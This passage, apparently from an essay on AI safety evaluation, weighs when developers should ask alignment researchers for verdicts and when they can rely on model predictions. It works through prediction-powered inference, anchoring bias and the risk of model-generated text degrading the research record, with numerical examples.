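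Asking the researchers would also save nothing if the developer could withdraw the system early enough to limit the harm to $10 million. A rejection would raise the chance that the argument fails to 40%, but releasing would still have the lower expected loss, at $4 million compared with $12 million for holding back. The uncertainty is the same in both versions of the example, but the researchers' verdict is worth paying for only in the version where the harm is irreversible.

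Jackson and colleagues distinguish uses of risk models in a similar way. Rough estimates may be enough to set priorities, but enforcing a safety threshold may require conservative assumptions and upper bounds. They also warn of circularity when language models estimate the risks of AI, because the estimates come from the same kind of system being assessed. This is a reason not to take the 10% in the example for granted.

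### When a reply changes the question

The calculation includes only the answers and options the developer has already listed. A researcher might reply that the argument applies to a system that makes predictions but not to the agent the developer plans to build around it. The developer could then release the predictive system alone, which wasn't one of the listed options.

Such replies can make it worth asking even when a yes or no would be useless. In the version with an early withdrawal, a 2% chance of a reply that saves $1.5 million is worth $30,000, which is more than the researchers cost. The rule therefore understates the value of asking, especially for the questions people understand least.

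The chance of a reply that nobody has thought of is hard to estimate, but a team can count how often it has received one. If three of its last 50 consultations led it to rewrite the question, 6% is a reasonable starting point. The team should first ask a model for objections, which takes little effort, and count only replies that were not among the model's objections.

### Correcting predictions with a random sample

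A team with thousands of questions can combine asking and predicting. It could test a predictor on some questions and, if the results are good, use predictions alone for the rest. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) argue in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that this approach can't rule out systematic bias. In one large comparison they cite, models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects in 156 experiments, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that hadn't been significant in people.

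The alternative is to keep asking researchers about a random sample and use their answers to correct the predictions. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) develops a general version of this method, which builds on older techniques from survey sampling. For an average, it works as follows.

1. Researchers judge n randomly chosen items, and a model predicts their verdicts on those items.
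2. The model also predicts verdicts on N other items.
3. The team averages the N predictions and subtracts the average gap between predicted and real verdicts on the n items.

Suppose a model approves 450 of 1,000 proposals. On a random sample of 100 others, it approves 44 and researchers approve 30. The model's approval rate on the sample is 14 percentage points higher than the researchers', so the corrected rate for the 1,000 proposals is 45% − 14% = 31%.

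If Y is the real verdict and f the predicted one, the variance of the corrected estimate is

Var(f − Y) / n + Var(f) / N.

Asking alone gives an estimate with variance Var(Y) / n. Predictions therefore help only if their errors vary sufficiently less than the verdicts do. A constant error doesn't matter, because the correction removes it.

To see how accurate a predictor has to be, suppose researchers judge 100 proposals, a model predicts their judgments on 1,000 others, and the true approval rate is 30%. If approval counts as 1 and rejection as 0, Var(Y) is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Estimating the approval rate from the researchers' answers alone gives a standard error of √(0.21 / 100) ≈ 0.046.

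Now let the predictor agree with researchers 80% of the time, with as many wrong approvals as wrong rejections. The difference f − Y is then 0 for 80% of proposals, +1 for 10% and −1 for 10%, so its variance is 0.20. The standard error of the combined estimate is

√(0.20 / 100 + 0.21 / 1,000) ≈ 0.047,

which is no improvement. At 95% agreement it is

√(0.05 / 100 + 0.21 / 1,000) ≈ 0.027,

about as good as putting 296 proposals to researchers.

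An agreement rate of 80% is less impressive here than it sounds, because two judges who each approved a random 30% of the proposals would agree 58% of the time.

### Giving weak predictions less weight

The plain method can do worse than ignoring the model. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this by multiplying the predictions by a weight λ, both in the main average and in the correction. A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the predictions. For an average, the best weight is

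λ = Cov(Y, f) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(f)).

The covariance Cov(Y, f) measures how much predictions and real verdicts vary together. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the predictor is biased. The table shows the same example with the best weight.

| Agreement with researchers | Standard error, plain method | Best weight | Standard error, weighted | Equivalent number of real verdicts, weighted |
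|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.065 | 0.04 | 0.046 | 100 |
| 80% | 0.047 | 0.48 | 0.040 | 133 |
| 90% | 0.035 | 0.69 | 0.031 | 212 |
| 95% | 0.027 | 0.80 | 0.025 | 340 |

With weighting, a predictor with 80% agreement adds the equivalent of 33 verdicts to the 100 real ones. Unlimited predictions would raise the total only from 133 to 138, because the 100 real verdicts limit how precisely the team can measure the model's errors.

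In practice the team has to estimate the best weight from the same small sample. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for normally distributed data, weighting beats asking alone only if the correlation between predictions and real answers exceeds 1/√(n − 2). The threshold is about 0.10 for 100 verdicts and 0.35 for ten. The predictor with 60% agreement has a correlation of about 0.05, so a team with 100 verdicts should probably leave it out.

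The gain also depends on the approval rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) studied a related correction and found that its advantage over human-only evaluation was largest when the true rate was near 50%.

A stricter limit applies when a team uses a predictor to grade a new model, such as one that answers alignment questions. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that if the predictor is no more accurate than the model it grades, no correction can reduce the number of real labels needed by more than half. The savings in the paper's experiments were even smaller. Predictors will often be no more accurate than the models they grade, because teams most want to grade the newest models.

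### What the correction can't do

A corrected average doesn't show which individual predictions are wrong. In the example with 450 approvals, the team learns that the model approves too many proposals, but not which approvals were mistaken. The correction therefore doesn't help a developer who needs a verdict on one safety argument.

The method also can't recover an argument that the predictor missed. If a researcher rejects a proposal because of a flaw nobody else has noticed, her verdict enters the average as a 0. The flaw may affect 50 other proposals, but the team will learn this only if somebody reads her reason. Because the correction moves the estimate towards the researchers' average, it preserves any mistake they share.

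Finally, the sample of answers has to be random. Suppose researchers answer every question about proposals they would approve but skip half of those about proposals they would reject. If the true approval rate is 30%, they return 30 approvals and 35 rejections for every 100 questions, so the approval rate appears to be 46%. Song and colleagues show that when the chance of getting an answer depends on what that answer would be, every method they tested is biased, including using the human answers alone. Following up on unanswered questions from the original sample may therefore matter more than improving the predictor.

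More predictions can't replace asking a sample of researchers. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that a model's comparisons alone don't reveal whether it prefers an answer for its quality or its presentation. A few trusted human labels can test for such a bias.

### A procedure for using both

A team with many questions could combine the two methods in five steps.

1. Predict the verdict on every item, and save the predictions with the model's name, the wording and the date.
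2. Give every item a known chance of going to researchers, with higher chances for uncertain and novel items and certainty for those with high stakes.
3. Have researchers answer before they see the prediction, and record their reasons and confidence as well as their scores.
4. Show them the prediction and the model's objections. If they change their minds, keep both answers.
5. Correct the averages with the answers from step 3, and only then let the predictor learn from them.

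The order in step 5 matters because a predictor that has already seen the researchers' answers will seem more accurate than it is. Song and colleagues call this double-dipping and show that it makes confidence intervals too narrow. If the team can't wait, it can split the answers into groups and test the predictor on each group after training it only on the others.

The reasons recorded in step 3 help the team decide how to handle a disagreement. If a researcher misread the item, the team can ask her again. If three researchers independently name a problem that never appeared in the model's output, the team should look for it in the items that nobody checked. Lorenz and Fritz also found the misread ransom figure through written reasons.

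### Asking more often where the model is unsure

The items most worth asking about in step 2 aren't typical, so choosing them would bias a simple average of the gaps. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) corrects for this by dividing each observed gap by the item's chance of selection. An item with a 5% chance counts 20 times, because on average it stands for 20 similar items. An item that researchers were certain to judge counts once, and its real verdict replaces the prediction. The average stays unbiased as long as every item has some chance of selection. In the paper's experiments, the method at best saved more than 80% of the labels that asking alone would have needed.

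Asking researchers more often about the proposals a model is unsure of helps only if the model's uncertainty predicts its errors. Suppose a team has 1,000 proposals, of which researchers would approve 30%, and can get about 100 verdicts. The model marks 200 proposals as uncertain and is wrong on 40% of them, compared with 5% of the other 800. If each proposal has a 10% chance of being sent to researchers, the estimated approval rate has a standard error of 0.036. Raising the chance to 20% for the uncertain proposals and lowering it to 7.5% for the rest reduces the standard error to 0.032.

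But if the model is wrong on 12% of both groups, the same choice increases the standard error to 0.039. The total number of mistakes hasn't changed, but more of them are now among proposals that researchers rarely check, and each one they find counts about 13 times. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) addresses this weakness. So does Ma and Candès's *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026), whose method learns how strongly to rely on the model's uncertainty scores. Since predictors can be overconfident on new questions, a team shouldn't move far from equal chances until it has checked those scores against real verdicts.

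Uncertain items may also need several researchers each, since one person's answer is a poor guide to the view of a divided group.

### Answering before seeing the prediction

Researchers who see a prediction first may anchor on it and give answers too close to it, which would make the correction too small. In the example with a 14-point gap, researchers who moved halfway towards the model's verdicts would approve 37% of the sample on average. The measured gap would shrink to 7 points, and the corrected approval rate would be 38% instead of 31%.

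Experience reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

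Questions about mammograms have correct answers, which should make bad suggestions easier to resist. Hope Schroeder, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara (2025) studied subjective labelling tasks in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* Crowdworkers who saw a language model's suggestions often adopted them, which significantly changed the distribution of labels. These workers felt more confident but didn't work faster. Models also scored better when the researchers evaluated them against these labels.

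Answering first makes people more independent, though not always more accurate. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the tool's output were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong, and they took no longer overall. This supports keeping both the answer people give before seeing the prediction, which is needed to measure the model's errors, and the answer they give afterward, which may include a real correction.

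### What happens to the record if nobody asks

Predictors depend on a written record that researchers keep adding to. If developers stop consulting researchers, some of their reasons and objections will never be written down. Programming offers a partial precedent. Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs (2024) found that activity on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, fell by about 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, relative to similar sites where people had less access to ChatGPT or less use for it. Alignment researchers also write to persuade one another and build a reputation, so their output might fall less.

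Text written by language models can also enter the record under human names. Weixin Liang and colleagues (2024) estimated that models had substantially modified 6.5% to 16.9% of the text in peer reviews submitted to several AI conferences after ChatGPT's release. A predictor that learns from such reviews would partly imitate other models.

A simple model shows when this becomes serious. Suppose each new predictor repeats the record's current error e and adds a bias b of its own. If its predictions make up a share s of the next record and real verdicts make up the rest, the record's next error is

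s × (e + b).

The error settles at sb / (1 − s), where s is the share of the record that comes from models and b is the bias. With a bias of 2 percentage points, it settles at 2 points if half the record comes from models and at 18 points if 90% does. If the whole record comes from models, the error keeps growing by 2 points each time.

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024) found that language models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models lost rare content first. A predictor of researchers' opinions trained on earlier predictions could lose minority views in the same way. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that models avoided this problem when developers kept the original human data and added the model output to it. But old human data won't show how researchers' views have changed since, so a predictor of current opinion also needs new answers from researchers.

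The decision rule doesn't count this benefit, because much of it goes to other people. Suppose a researcher's answer costs $100 and would be worth $60 to each of three teams. No team would pay for it alone, although it is worth $180 to them together. They could share the cost of a regular random sample and publish the answers with dates and reasons. They should also label any predicted verdicts they publish, so later developers can exclude them from training data.
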